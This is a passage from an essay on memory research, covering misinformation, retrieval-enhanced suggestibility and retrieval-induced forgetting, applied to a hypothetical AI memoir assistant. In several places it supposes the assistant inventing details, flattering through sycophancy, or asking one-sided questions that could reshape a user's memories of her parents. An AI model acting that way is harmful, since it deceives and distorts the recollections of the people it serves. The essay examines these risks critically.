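This makes reconsolidation a poor tool for deliberately influencing any one person. A company could partly get around the problem by trying different prompts on many users and comparing their earlier and later accounts, without knowing why some prompts worked. But the comparison would pick out any prompts that changed people's accounts, whether through reconsolidation or interference. Assistants already create the conditions for interference. When an assistant asks a follow-up question about an afternoon and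 adds an invented sentence about it, the same cue becomes linked to both the original memory and the invented detail.

The first premise therefore doesn't depend on the biology, and researchers can test it without establishing what happened to the stored memory.

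## False details introduced after recall

Psychologists usually study suggestion with a three-phase experiment that Loftus developed in the 1970s. People first watch an event, often a film or slides of a crime. They then read or hear an account of it with some false details. Finally, they answer questions about what they saw. The misinformation effect is lower accuracy on the details that were false in the account.

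*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* pools 480 studies of this kind from 1975 to 2025, with 59,079 participants in total. The average of their 1,998 estimates of the effect is g = 0.735. Hedges' g is Cohen's d, corrected slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate the difference between groups. If memory scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.735 means that about 77 per cent of people given no false details would score higher than the average person who was given them.

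Results vary widely around this average. The review attributes an estimated 92 per cent of the variation to real differences between studies and the rest to chance. The variance it reports corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.83, larger than the average effect, so some versions of the experiment probably produce a very large effect and others none. The review suggests that the misinformation effect may be several related effects.

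The effect was larger in experiments where people who were given no false details remembered the event well. This makes sense because the effect is a loss of accuracy, and people can't lose a detail they never knew. Ruth may have stored nothing about where her mother was. If so, the sentence about the car would fill a gap in her memory, whereas the false detail in most of these experiments contradicted a true one.

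In the standard experiment, participants don't have to recall the event until the final test, but in Ruth's conversations the assistant asks her to recall it first.

### Recalling the film first

Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009), in *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility*, added the missing recall phase. They had good reason to expect that recall would protect people against false details, because of the testing effect, a well-established finding that people remember material longer if they practise recalling it than if they study it again.

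Thirty-six students watched about 40 minutes of the television thriller *24*. Half of them then answered questions about 24 details, such as what a terrorist used to knock out a flight attendant (a hypodermic syringe), without being told whether they were right. The other half played Tetris for the same twelve minutes. After about 25 minutes of unrelated tasks, everyone listened to an eight-minute recap of the show. It repeated eight details correctly, left out eight and changed eight, so some people heard that the terrorist had used a chloroform rag. Everyone then answered the 24 questions, with instructions to report what they had seen in the show.

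When asked about details that the recap had changed, students who had recalled the film before the recap gave the false answer about 20 percentage points more often than those who had played Tetris. The two groups were about equally accurate on details that the recap left out, at 65 and 62 per cent. Recall therefore harmed the students' memory only of details that the recap later changed.

Sixty older adults, with an average age of about 73, showed a similar increase. When Chan and colleagues compared groups with equal vocabulary scores, those who had recalled the film first gave the false answer for 50 per cent of the changed details, against 32 per cent for those who had not. The older adults remembered much less of the film than the students did but picked up about as many false details.

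This is retrieval-enhanced suggestibility, and the experiment makes the comparison needed for premise 1. Chan, Manley and Lang (2017), in *Retrieval-Enhanced Suggestibility*, found that the effect persisted when people had to recognise details on the final test instead of recalling them. People whose answers had been less consistent across the earlier tests also made more errors on the final test. However, a University of California dissertation with the same main title notes that many other studies have found mixed or null results.

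### Did they lose the syringe?

Chan and colleagues considered two explanations. One was reconsolidation, in which answering the questions opened the memory of the film to interference from the recap. The other was that answering the questions helped people learn the recap. Someone who has just tried to remember how the terrorist knocked out the attendant will probably listen more closely when the recap reaches that moment, and so learn the detail about the chloroform rag better.

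People should have forgotten the syringe if the first explanation is right, but they may remember both the syringe and the rag if the second is. To test this, Chan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 new students. On the final test, the students could now answer each question with everything they remembered, whether it came from the film or the recap.

Students who had recalled the film first gave 21 percentage points more of the false details. They gave the original details about as often as the other students, 54 per cent of the time against 52. This fits the second explanation. However, earlier recall improved memory of the film by 13 points for details the recap had left out, but hardly at all for details it had changed. Chan and colleagues took this as tentative evidence for the first explanation, that recall had opened the memory to interference, though they acknowledged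 that a well-learned false answer might also block the true one during the test.

In 2013 Chan and LaPaglia made the stronger claim that false details introduced after recall had impaired people's memory of the original event, without drugs or electric shocks. Chan told BrainFacts' *Changing Your Mind* that scientists were divided when they first heard the findings, and that some "didn't believe the results". *Does Reactivating a Witnessed Memory Increase Its Susceptibility to Impairment* reproduces retrieval-enhanced suggestibility with different materials but argues that Chan and LaPaglia's findings could be interpreted in other ways.

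*Testing potentiates new learning in the misinformation paradigm* (Gordon and Thomas, 2013) tested for direct signs of attention. Ninety students watched the same episode of *24* and then read the recap one sentence at a time, while the researchers timed how long each student took to press the space bar. Students who had not recalled the episode spent about a third of a second longer on sentences with a false detail than on neutral ones, while those who had already answered questions about the same details spent more than a second longer.

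People may have paused longer because they noticed the contradiction, but this did not protect them from the false detail. In a further experiment with 121 students, Gordon and Thomas again allowed two answers to each question. Students who had answered the same questions before the recap gave both the true and the false detail 38 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for those who had not. Earlier recall had helped them learn the false detail, and they still remembered the true one. In the first experiment, which allowed only one answer, students who had recalled the film first were less accurate, at 50 per cent against 65 per cent for those who had not. Much of what looks like memory loss in these experiments may come from having to choose between two details that people still remember.

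Other results are consistent with this. *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* (Thomas, Gordon and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which people had to do a second task while reading the recap. Earlier recall then made no difference to how many false details they reported, presumably because they had no attention to spare. In the paper's own first experiment, some people who had not recalled the film read a recap with the important sentences in red and the details underlined. They reported 33 per cent of the false details, compared with 34 per cent for people who had recalled the film and 23 per cent for those who had neither recalled it nor seen the red text.

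The timing is also a problem for the reconsolidation explanation. In Chan's first experiments, the memory of the film was less than an hour old when the recap began, so on the usual view it would still have been consolidating for the first time. Chan and colleagues reply that some researchers think consolidation can finish within minutes. Even so, attention explains more of the results and doesn't require the memory to be in a special state.

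Manley and Chan discuss a third possibility, that people who have just taken a memory test are more likely to find the later account credible. This could apply to an assistant's draft, since Ruth recognises nearly everything in it as her own.

If recall works by directing attention, an assistant's questions would affect which of its mistakes people learn. If the assistant asks Ruth what the boat looked like and then describes the boat, she is likely to read the description closely. But the question need not be about the false detail itself. Gordon and Thomas asked some students only about related details, such as how many joints a mother found in her daughter's room, and then gave them a false account of where in the room the mother found them. These students reported 32 per cent of the false details, compared with 37 per cent for students who had answered questions about the false details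 themselves and 19 per cent for those who had recalled nothing. Talking about the rowing could similarly make Ruth more likely to accept a false detail about where her mother was that afternoon.

### The wrong name for a bank

Recall can make people more or less suggestible, and one pair of experiments found both effects with the same film. LaPaglia and Chan showed people a robbery at the City Central Bank. Some people then heard a narrative that called it the City Towers Bank and included other false details. They picked up more of these details if they had recalled the film beforehand. Others got the same false details in questions. For example, a question about what the manager was discussing with her employees in the first scene mentioned the City Towers Bank in passing. In this group, people who had recalled the film picked up fewer false details than those who had not.

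In *Telling a good story*, LaPaglia and Chan (2019) suspected that the question form mattered less than the amount of story around the false detail. They drew on fuzzy-trace theory, according to which people store two records of an event. One holds exact details, such as the name City Central Bank, and the other holds the general sense, here that the robbery took place at a bank. People following a flowing story attend to its general sense and may take in the wrong name as part of it. An isolated question gives them little story to follow, so they are more likely to compare the exact detail with what they remember. Earlier recall strengthens the record of exact details, which makes this comparison easier.

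LaPaglia and Chan tested the idea in three experiments with 120 students each. Everyone watched a 25-minute robbery episode from a television series. Half then answered 14 questions about it and half played Tetris. After a 20-minute video on another subject, everyone read material containing false versions of seven of the 14 details covered by the questions. About 25 minutes later, everyone answered the 14 questions using only their memory of the episode.

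In the first experiment, the false details came in a narrative. Some people read all of it, and others read only the passages with those details. In the second, the false details came in questions, either alone or with the rest of the story between them. In the third, everyone read the same narrative, but LaPaglia and Chan shuffled the surrounding passages for some people, keeping the passages with the tested details in their usual places. The percentages below are the share of false details that people later reported as part of the film.

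| How the false details came | Recalled the film first | Did not recall it first | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full narrative | 53% | 36% | +17 |
| Narrative without the surrounding story | 36% | 37% | −1 |
| Questions with the surrounding story | 36% | 24% | +12 |
| Questions alone | 19% | 32% | −13 |
| Narrative in order | 40% | 23% | +17 |
| Narrative with the surrounding story shuffled | 30% | 27% | +3 |

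Earlier recall made people more suggestible whenever the false details came with a coherent story, even if the details were in questions. It had no clear effect when LaPaglia and Chan put the details in a narrative but removed or shuffled the surrounding story. When the details were in questions with no story, earlier recall made people less suggestible.

The third experiment is the best controlled because the ordered and shuffled versions were the same length. In the first two, the full version of the material was twice as long as the short one, so people also spent longer reading and waited longer for the test. But the third experiment's result is the least certain, because the difference in recall's effect between the ordered and shuffled versions fell just short of statistical significance. The case for the explanation therefore depends on all three experiments having found effects in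 the same direction.

People were confident in some of these errors. In the first experiment, LaPaglia and Chan looked separately at answers people said they were sure or very sure of. Among people who had read the full narrative, 56 per cent of these answers were false for those who had recalled the film first, and 38 per cent for those who had not. The increases in the other two experiments were smaller and not statistically significant.

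Among people who had recalled the film and then read the full narrative, those who had answered a question wrongly during the first recall later gave the false detail 68 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent after a correct answer. LaPaglia and Chan warn that the questions people got wrong were probably harder, so the mistake itself may not have caused the difference. But the finding does suggest that a user who struggles to answer a question about the past may readily accept an answer that the system supplies.

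### When recall protects people

Other researchers found that recall protected people or made no difference. Gordon and Thomas describe an experiment in which Gabbert and colleagues showed people a video of a robbery and had some of them fill in a structured form for witnesses, the self-administered interview. Those people were less susceptible to false details afterwards. Lane and colleagues had people review an event in their own words and found that this made them neither more nor less susceptible.

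Both procedures gave people more control over what they recalled than Chan's questions did. Gordon and Thomas suggest that this may explain the conflicting results, because a person who describes an event freely may never mention the details that someone later gets wrong. If so, an open request such as "Tell me about that holiday" would be safer than a list of specific questions. LaPaglia and Chan think this is unlikely to be the main reason, because experiments that varied the format of the first test did not explain the conflict.

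How soon the false details come after recall may matter too. In *Immediate interviewing increases children's suggestibility in the short term*, Otgaar, Chan and colleagues showed children a video and interviewed half of them using a well-established protocol for child witnesses. The interview made the children more suggestible when the false details followed immediately, but not when they came a week later. A memoir assistant writes its draft straight after the conversation, so any false details in it would come soon after recall. Its makers could delay the draft by a week, but few customers would want to wait.

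A delay before the final test has had inconsistent effects. Thomas and colleagues repeated their first experiment with 132 new people, but tested them two days after they read the recap. By then, people who had recalled the film first reported no more false details than anyone else. They were also more accurate overall (60 per cent) than those who had read the ordinary recap without recalling the film (46 per cent). Thomas and colleagues think the false details came to mind easily while they were fresh, and that the benefit of having practised the true ones appeared once the false ones came to mind less easily.

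In *Paradoxical Effects of Testing* (2011), Chan and Langley tested people after a week and found that earlier recall improved accurate memory but still led people to report more false details. Premise 3 would be doubtful if the extra suggestibility disappeared within days. Thomas and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that the two experiments might disagree because of how people received the recap. Chan and Langley played theirs as a recording, so people could not slow down, whereas people in the two-day experiment read at their own speed and could stop at a detail that seemed wrong. If Thomas and colleagues are right, Ruth would have a better chance of catching an error in a written draft than in a summary that an assistant reads to her over the phone.

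In both experiments, people encountered each false detail only once. A delay may help Ruth much less, because she can reread the sentence about the car whenever she opens the book.

### Why the average shows no effect

In the pooled analysis of the misinformation effect, testing people after the event did not reliably change the size of the effect. This appears to contradict Chan and colleagues. Recall may make no difference in most circumstances, or it may strengthen the effect in some and weaken it in others, so that the changes cancel out in the average.

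In LaPaglia and Chan's second experiment, earlier recall raised the share of false details people reported by 12 percentage points when the questions came with the story, and lowered it by 13 points when the questions stood alone. The average of the two is a fall of half a point, so a researcher who saw only that average would wrongly conclude that recall had no effect.

The pooled analysis may also miss some of the false details people learn, because it defines the misinformation effect as a loss of accuracy. When Chan and colleagues allowed two answers, earlier recall greatly increased the number of false details people reported but barely changed how often they gave the true ones. Someone who gives both the syringe and the chloroform rag has lost no accuracy by this measure, but has still learned something false.

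This doesn't prove that opposite effects explain the pooled result, and retrieval-enhanced suggestibility may just be weaker than the early experiments suggested. Most of the experiments that found it come from Chan, Thomas and their collaborators, who often used the same episode of *24* and fairly small groups, so a problem with the method could affect many of the results. A better analysis would sort the studies by how much of the story came with the false details and how long people waited, and would count false answers separately from true answers that were lost. If the effect of recall changed direction between these groups of studies, as LaPaglia and Chan predict, the null average would no longer be evidence against retrieval-enhanced suggestibility.

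So far, the evidence supports only a narrower version of premise 1, in which recall makes people more suggestible when a coherent account containing the false detail follows soon afterwards.

### A walk through two museums

A robbery watched on television is a poor substitute for a person's own past because the viewers did not experience it themselves. In *Modifying Memory*, St. Jacques and Schacter (2013) came closer to the memories a memoir assistant works with by creating real experiences whose details they could check.

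In St. Jacques and Schacter's first study, 42 young adults walked through two adjoining museums at Harvard, each wearing a camera that took a photograph every 15 seconds. The tour had 32 parts, each with six stops, such as a display case. It came in two versions, which differed only in the last two stops of each part. The researchers therefore had plausible photographs of stops from the other version, which each person had walked past or near but not visited. Each person's camera also recorded whether they had strayed from the route.

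Two days later, participants saw short sequences of photographs from three-quarters of the parts. Some sequences showed the stops in the order the participant had visited them, while others changed the order of the last four. Half a second after each sequence, a photograph of a stop from the other tour appeared, and participants said whether it was related to what they had just seen. After another two days, they took a memory test in which they saw pairs of photographs and had to say yes only if they had visited both stops.

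Reminders improved people's memories of their own tours but also led them to claim stops they had never made. After a reminder in the right order, participants accepted 77 per cent of the true pairs and 64 per cent of the pairs that included a stop from the other tour. After a reminder in the wrong order, the figures were 71 and 59 per cent. For parts of the tour that had not appeared in the second session, they were 65 and 38 per cent.

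The rise from 38 to 64 per cent can't show what recall did, because each reminder came with a photograph from the other tour. People who had no reminder of a part had not seen the extra photograph, and having seen it before could by itself make a stop feel familiar. The fair comparison is between 64 and 59 per cent, because in both cases people had a reminder and saw an extra photograph, and only the order of the reminder differed. The better reminder increased false memories by only five percentage points.

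A second study, with 41 people, varied the viewpoint of the reminder photographs. Some came from the person's own camera, and others showed the same stops from a different angle or height. Participants said they relived the tour more strongly when they saw their own pictures. The share of false stops they accepted was 23 percentage points higher after their own pictures, and 16 points higher after the altered ones, than for similar photographs from parts of the tour without a reminder. The difference between the two kinds of reminder was not quite significant overall, and was clear only in the half of participants whose sense of reliving had differed most between the two kinds.

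St. Jacques and Schacter interpret these results as evidence that stronger reactivation makes a memory easier to update. They accept that source monitoring could also contribute, because a reminder that closely matches the original visit makes the new photograph harder to tell apart from it. Both explanations are relevant to assistants that ask for sights and sounds when helping someone write a memoir. If vivid recall makes people more likely to absorb new details, these questions would improve the memoir but also increase the risk that people remember an invented detail as real.

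The museum study fits the theory of reconsolidation better than the television experiments do, because people's memories were two days old and had had time to consolidate. It also shows that people can come to claim they did things they had not done on a real walk through a building. But the false stops were other displays in the same exhibit, so they were nearly interchangeable with the true ones, and people had little reason to care which display they had looked at. Ruth may find it easier to resist a claim that her mother sat in a car all afternoon, though after fifty years she has much less to check it against.

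### A drafted chapter and a bare question

Ruth reads the sentence about the car twice, first in a draft soon after she describes the lake. The draft tells the story in order and is full of details she has just supplied, much like LaPaglia and Chan's full narrative. With that narrative, earlier recall raised the share of false details people adopted from 36 to 53 per cent. As Ruth reads, she will probably be following the story and judging how it sounds. She has little reason to compare each sentence with her memory, and the assistant's fluent writing makes her even less likely to do so.

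The second time, a month later, the false detail comes in passing in a question about something else, as the City Towers Bank did. If the question is asked alone, LaPaglia and Chan's results suggest that having recalled the lake could help Ruth reject the false detail. But assistants often summarise earlier conversations before asking something new. A question that followed a paragraph about the cabin and the rowing lesson would be more like the ones LaPaglia and Chan presented with the surrounding story, which made people who had recalled the film more suggestible.

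Recall can protect Ruth from a false detail only if she has an exact memory to compare with the question. If the assistant asked whether the blister on her heel had stopped her rowing, she would probably notice the mistake, because she has just described a blister on her thumb. But she never described where her mother was and may not know. When she tries to check the detail about the car, the clearest thing she finds may be the paragraph she saved a month ago.

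Before writing the chapter, a memoir company could help Ruth check the material by giving her a transcript of her own words or a list of separate facts to confirm. LaPaglia and Chan's shuffled narrative was harder to follow, and people who had recalled the film before reading it were no longer clearly more suggestible than people who had not. A list might have a similar effect, but a study of students' memories of a television robbery isn't enough to show that it would. A list would also be a less attractive product than a finished chapter.

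## What repeated recall does without any false information

Suppose Ruth's assistant asked about the lake every few weeks, recorded her answers word for word and added nothing of its own. Its questions could still change what she remembers, because recalling an event affects how easily and accurately a person recalls it the next time. Recall can also affect related memories the assistant never asked about.

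### What practice strengthens

Repeated recall mostly helps people remember the things they recall. Liu, Kent and Briscoe (2025), in *Effects of Selective Retrieval Practice on Older Adults*, taught people 48 Chinese words from eight categories, such as tools and vegetables. They then had the participants practise recalling twelve of them on three days over the following week. On the eighth day, adults aged 60 to 74 remembered 72 per cent of the words they had practised, compared with 38 per cent of words from categories they had not practised at all. Adults aged 18 to 25 remembered 81 and 48 per cent.

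The benefit extends to memory for events. In *The effect of response modality on witness statements* (Gomes, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 93 students watched a three-minute film in which two men hide and move a corpse. Two-thirds then completed the self-administered interview, either speaking or typing. A week later, they gave more detailed accounts than the students who had not done the interview. Speaking took less time than typing and produced about as much correct information, which is encouraging for memoir services that work by phone. However, giving an early account did not make students less susceptible to a misleading news report they read four days after the film.

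Some researchers think reconsolidation is responsible for part of the strengthening. In *Repeated Labilization-Reconsolidation Processes Strengthen Declarative Memory in Humans*, people learned five pairs of nonsense syllables in a setting with its own lighting, picture and music. The next day the experimenters recreated the setting and showed one syllable, but gave people no chance to write down its partner. People who got this incomplete reminder two or four times made fewer errors on the third day than people who got it once, and one reminder was no better than none. People who were allowed to write down the partner, and did so twice, did no better than people who got one incomplete reminder. The experimenters concluded that the mismatch between being prompted and having no chance to answer had strengthened the memory, and that recall alone had not.

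This is hard to reconcile with the testing effect, which appears when people simply practise recalling. The groups had only ten to thirteen members, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit of complete recall. It is safer to expect ordinary questions about the lake to help Ruth remember the tin roof and the blister, though they may also preserve her mistakes. In earlier work cited by Gomes and colleagues, Pickel found that people who gave a wrong detail in their first account tended to repeat it in later ones.

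### How a small error can persist

Retrieval-induced distortion is a change in a memory caused by recalling it. Bridge and Paller (2012), in *Neural Correlates of Reactivation and Retrieval-Induced Distortion*, studied it by measuring how far people misplaced objects on a computer screen. Twelve people learned where 180 pictured objects belonged within an area about 16 centimetres square. They dragged each object to where they thought it went, saw the correct position, and continued until they had placed it within 3.9 centimetres twice in a row. The next day they placed 120 of the objects again, without finding out whether they were right. On the third day they placed all 180.

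On that last day, people placed the objects they had recalled on the second day an average of 4.92 centimetres from their true positions, but only 3.59 centimetres from where they had put them the day before. They placed about 69 per cent of these objects closer to the previous day's position than to the true one. But they were still more accurate with these objects than with the ones they had not recalled on the second day, so the practice had improved their memories while also preserving their mistakes.

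Recall may not explain the pattern, because a person's memory of where an object belonged might already have shifted overnight, before the second session. If the person then reported the same shifted memory on both days, the two answers would be close together even if recalling had changed nothing. Bridge and Paller acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They did record brain activity during the second session, and found a stronger signal, 0.7 to 1 second after an object appeared, for objects that people later placed near that day's answer. This suggests that people were storing the answer as they gave it. But a person who was already sure of a wrong position might produce the same signal, and the finding comes from only twelve people.

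If recall does pull a memory towards the latest answer, small errors could accumulate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the cabin stood 40 metres from the lake and Ruth at first remembers this correctly. Each time the assistant asks, her answer differs a little from her memory, and her memory then moves halfway towards that answer.

| Recall | Memory before (metres) | Slip | Her answer | Memory afterwards |
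|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | +20 | 60 | 50 |
| Second | 50 | +10 | 60 | 55 |
| Third | 55 | −10 | 45 | 50 |
| Fourth | 50 | +20 | 70 | 60 |

After four conversations, Ruth remembers the distance as 60 metres, although nobody has suggested a figure. Without the halfway rule, her answers would have varied but her memory would have stayed at 40 metres.

Slips in random directions partly cancel out. If a typical slip is 20 metres, the typical drift after n recalls is 10 × √n metres, or 20 metres after four recalls and 40 after sixteen. Slips mostly in one direction add up faster. If Ruth overstated the distance by an average of 10 metres each time, perhaps because a longer walk to the water makes a better story, her memory would move about 5 metres per telling, and after sixteen tellings she would remember the cabin as 120 metres from the lake. This arithmetic suggests that a consistent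 reason for error matters more than ordinary carelessness, though real memories needn't follow this rule, and practice might make her answers steadier.

### The banana and the silver

Recalling some things can make related things harder to recall, which psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting. *Temporal effects of exercise on retrieval-induced forgetting* (Loprinzi, Shopeju and Storm, 2026) describes the standard experiment. People study pairs such as fruit–orange, fruit–banana and metal–silver. They then practise recalling "orange" from the cue "fruit–or", but don't practise "banana" or any of the metals. On the final test they usually remember "orange" best. If they remember "banana" less well than "silver", which they also didn't practise, recalling "orange" has harmed their memory of "banana".

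Psychologists disagree about the cause. Many think people suppress "banana" while searching for "orange", because the same cue brings both to mind. Others think "orange" has become so strong that it comes to mind first and blocks the alternatives, or that people search their memory of the practice session, where "banana" never appeared. None of these explanations requires the memory of "banana" to be gone.

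Barnier, Hung and Conway extended the finding to people's memories of their own lives in 2004, and Cuc, Koppel and Hirst showed in 2007 that the effect can spread to someone who only listens. *Forgetting Our Personal Past* (Stone, Barnier and colleagues, 2012) combined the two. In its first experiment, 48 strangers each supplied memories to fit words such as "happy", "patient" and "horrified". The next day the experimenter paired them up and read one person's memories aloud to both. One of them, the speaker, then recalled two of the four memories for each of three words, three times each, and the listener rated how relevant each memory was to their own identity. After a ten-minute puzzle, the two separately listed as many of the original memories as they could, with a minute for each word.

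Stone and colleagues repeated the experiment with couples recalling shared experiences, then ran two versions in which people talked freely about the memories. The table shows the percentage of the memories that people later recalled, combining speakers and listeners.

| Who took part | Memories recalled during practice or conversation | Other memories for the same word | Memories for words that did not come up |
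|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, set practice | 71% | 30% | 56% |
| Couples, set practice | 70% | 29% | 55% |
| Strangers, free conversation | 70% | 22% | 57% |
| Couples, free conversation | 79% | 38% | 63% |

Listeners showed the same pattern as speakers. In the first experiment, some listeners heard a stranger recount some of the listeners' own memories. They later recalled 80 per cent of the memories the stranger had recounted and 67 per cent of those linked to words that had not come up. They recalled only 44 per cent of the memories that the stranger had left out but that were linked to the same words as the recounted ones. An assistant that reads a selective summary back to Ruth would put her in a similar position.

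The results with set practice are more convincing than those from conversation because the experimenter chose which memories people practised and varied the choice between pairs, so the neglected memories shouldn't have been weaker to begin with. In conversation, people may mention their strongest memories for a word and leave out weaker ones that they would have struggled to recall on the test anyway. Stone and colleagues checked whether the memories people mentioned were also the ones they had come up with first on the previous day, and found no sign that they were. This makes that explanation less likely, but the order in which memories come to mind is only a rough measure of their strength.

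The forgetting spreads to a listener only if the listener recalls along with the speaker. In Cuc and colleagues' experiment with word pairs, listeners showed this forgetting when they checked whether the speaker was right, but not when they judged how smoothly the speaker recalled. Checking a draft carefully is Ruth's best defence against an invented detail, but this evidence suggests it might also make her more likely to forget what the draft omits.

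*Building consensus about the past* also reports this effect for a story, including when two people discussed the story freely. *Forgetting the Unforgettable Through Conversation* reports a similar effect even for people's memories of the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to Stone and colleagues, however, people in that study were slower to recognise the unmentioned details but had not forgotten them.

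"Forgetting" is also a strong word for Stone and colleagues' results. Their participants failed to list a memory within a minute of seeing a one-word cue, but many would probably have remembered the event at once if asked about it directly.

### Minutes, weeks and fifty years

The effect often fades. Loprinzi and colleagues tested 372 young adults twice, 25 or 45 minutes apart. On the first test, recall of words like "banana" was 6.9 percentage points lower than recall of comparable words from unpractised categories. On the second test, the gap was 4.6 points, mostly because people had recovered some of the neglected words. Earlier studies also found that the gap shrank over a day or a week, though others found that it lasted at least that long.

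The timing of the practice may matter even more than the timing of the test. In *The critical importance of timing of retrieval practice* (Kriechbaum and Bäuml, 2023), students learned 15 unrelated nouns, then either practised recalling ten of them or sorted numbers. Those who practised two minutes after learning recalled about 26 percentage points fewer of the other five nouns than those who sorted numbers. Practising after 8 or 14 minutes made no difference. Practising after 20 minutes improved recall of the other nouns by about 22 points, and in a later experiment practice still helped after two hours, two days and a week.

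Kriechbaum and Bäuml explain this through the mental context in which people learn something, meaning whatever else is on their minds at the time. Two minutes later the context has hardly changed, so recalling one word does little to restore it. Instead, the main effect is that the words compete, and recalling one makes the others harder to recall. Once the context has faded, recalling a few words helps restore it, and the restored context helps people recall the rest. If personal memories work the same way, asking Ruth about the rowing should help her remember other things about the lake.

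This can be reconciled with the study by Stone and colleagues, whose participants recalled events from years earlier and still lost access to related ones. The experimenter had read all the memories aloud shortly before the practice began, so the list was fresh even though the events were old. Ruth's assistant would recreate those conditions if it showed her a summary of thirty childhood stories and then asked about six of them, but not if it simply asked about a holiday she hadn't thought of since 1976.

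Kriechbaum and Bäuml tested students, so their reassuring findings may not apply to older adults. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, practice began two days after learning. On the eighth day, younger adults recalled unpractised words from practised categories about as well as words from other categories (47 and 48 per cent). Older adults recalled 26 per cent of the unpractised words and 38 per cent of the words from other categories.

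Liu and colleagues then tested connected prose, which usually protects related material from being forgotten because one fact leads to the next. New participants read two passages, one about a mountain and one about golden monkeys, and practised six of the twelve facts from one of them. Practice helped younger adults remember the other six facts in that passage. They later recalled 57 per cent of these, compared with 47 per cent of the facts from the unpractised passage. The pattern reversed in older adults, who recalled 29 per cent and 39 per cent respectively. Liu and colleagues suggest that older adults' poorer sleep and greater difficulty in connecting information might explain the difference between the age groups, but they tested neither explanation directly.

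At 58, Ruth is a little younger than these older adults, but many people who write memoirs are their age. The result needs to be replicated, especially with personal memories, because the study used facts about monkeys. If it holds, the people most likely to use a memoir assistant would also be the ones most harmed by selective questions. Liu and colleagues add that the forgetting occurs when people recall the practised material, but not when they only reread it. Looking through a few old photographs might therefore cause less forgetting of the neglected memories than answering questions about the same events.

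### Telling it to someone

When people recount an event, they usually choose details to suit a listener and a purpose, and that choice can affect what they remember later. In 1978 the psychologists Tory Higgins and William Rholes had students read about a man and then write a description of him for someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students slanted their descriptions to suit the reader, and their later memories of what they had read were slanted the same way. This did not happen to students who knew the reader's opinion but never wrote a description.

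In 2000, Barbara Tversky and Elizabeth Marsh asked people to read a story, write a biased letter about one of its characters and later recall the original story. People remembered more of the details that suited their letter, and their errors tended to favour its point of view. Practice explains part of this, because they had used some details in their letters and neglected others. But the bias appeared even when the letters contained hardly any details from the story. Writing for a purpose seems to have given people a way of organising the story, which they used again when they recalled it.

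Ruth is writing for her children, so she may leave out her parents' quarrels. If she described the same holiday to a support chatbot after a bad week, she might start with the quarrels. Either account could be true, and each would give her practice in seeing her childhood one way. The same kind of consistent bias made the cabin drift so far from the lake in the invented example.

A human listener sometimes disputes a slanted story, as Ruth's brother might by saying that the holiday wasn't like that. An assistant has no memory of the lake with which to contradict her. If it is prone to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, it might encourage whichever version she began with. The experiments by Higgins and Rholes and by Tversky and Marsh don't establish whether people adapt their stories to a machine as they do to a person.

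### Asking only about grievances

Suppose Ruth's father patiently taught her to row but missed most of her school concerts. One AI assistant keeps asking her about times he let her down, while another asks only about times he made her happy. Both record her answers accurately. The question is which memories would come to mind when someone mentioned her father after a year with one assistant or the other.

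The memories she has practised should come to mind more easily, and this is the best-supported part of the prediction. That alone would be enough to tilt what she recalls towards them. Liu and colleagues' older adults recalled 46 percentage points more of the practised words than of the neglected ones from the same categories. Measured against their recall of words from other categories, practice accounted for 34 points of that gap and forgetting for 12. Among the younger adults, practice accounted for 33 of the 34 points. In Stone and colleagues' first experiment, forgetting accounted for more of the gap than practice did, 26 points against 15, but that test came soon after people had heard the whole list.

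The second part of the prediction, that Ruth would lose access to memories of the opposite kind, has less support than it seems to. Stone and colleagues grouped memories by emotional words. When people practised some of their "horrified" memories, they had trouble listing their other "horrified" memories. Memories for words that did not come up were the unaffected baseline. Taken literally, this implies that questions about some of Ruth's grievances would make her other grievances harder to recall but would not affect her memory of the rowing lesson. Her happy memories would become harder to recall only if they competed with the grievances for a shared cue, such as the word "Dad".

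That is plausible, since people do think about their parents as individuals and not only under headings like "horrified". Stone and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a man tells the story of getting lost on a mountain with his girlfriend but omits the tension between them. Both might later find the tension harder to recall and come to see themselves as good travelling companions. But the tension is part of the same story as the rest of the trip, and when material is connected, practising some of it sometimes helps people remember the parts they left out. Similarly, a question about a missed concert might make the rowing lesson harder for Ruth to recall, or it might remind her that he made up for the concert at the lake.

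An assistant could end up asking one-sided questions without anyone planning it. People mostly tell a support chatbot about their troubles, so it asks more about those, and a memoir service may prefer warm stories because families buy the book as a gift. A company could also favour one side deliberately through its choice of questions. However, Ruth would spend only a few minutes a week with the app, and her brother, old photographs and her own habits of thought would also remind her of her father.

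Nearly all the evidence behind this worry comes from experiments that used word lists, pictures and short stories and tested people within minutes or days. Stone and colleagues used real personal memories, but over two days and with a human partner. To test the prediction, researchers could ask people to write down a wide range of memories of one parent, then randomly assign them to an assistant that asks about the good ones, the bad ones or both. Some months later, a neutral request such as "Tell me about your father" would show which memories came to mind, and direct questions about the missing ones would show whether people had forgotten them or merely not thought of them. The researchers would need to measure separately whether the change also altered people's opinion of the parent. They would have to rely on the original list of memories to detect any change, because checking the assistants'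 transcripts for false statements would not reveal it.

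## From a changed memory to a changed belief

Even if Ruth came to remember her mother waiting in the car, she might not think less of her. An assistant could change a detail of the holiday, such as who was in the boat. It could convince her of something that never happened, such as a quarrel between her parents on the last night. Or it could change only what she takes the facts to mean, so that a week she had always thought of as happy looks like the start of a bad marriage.

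Any of these changes can happen without the others. The students who remembered a chloroform rag instead of a syringe still knew that a terrorist had knocked out the flight attendant. If Ruth learned that her father had lost his job just before the holiday, she might see his silence at supper differently while remembering it exactly as before.

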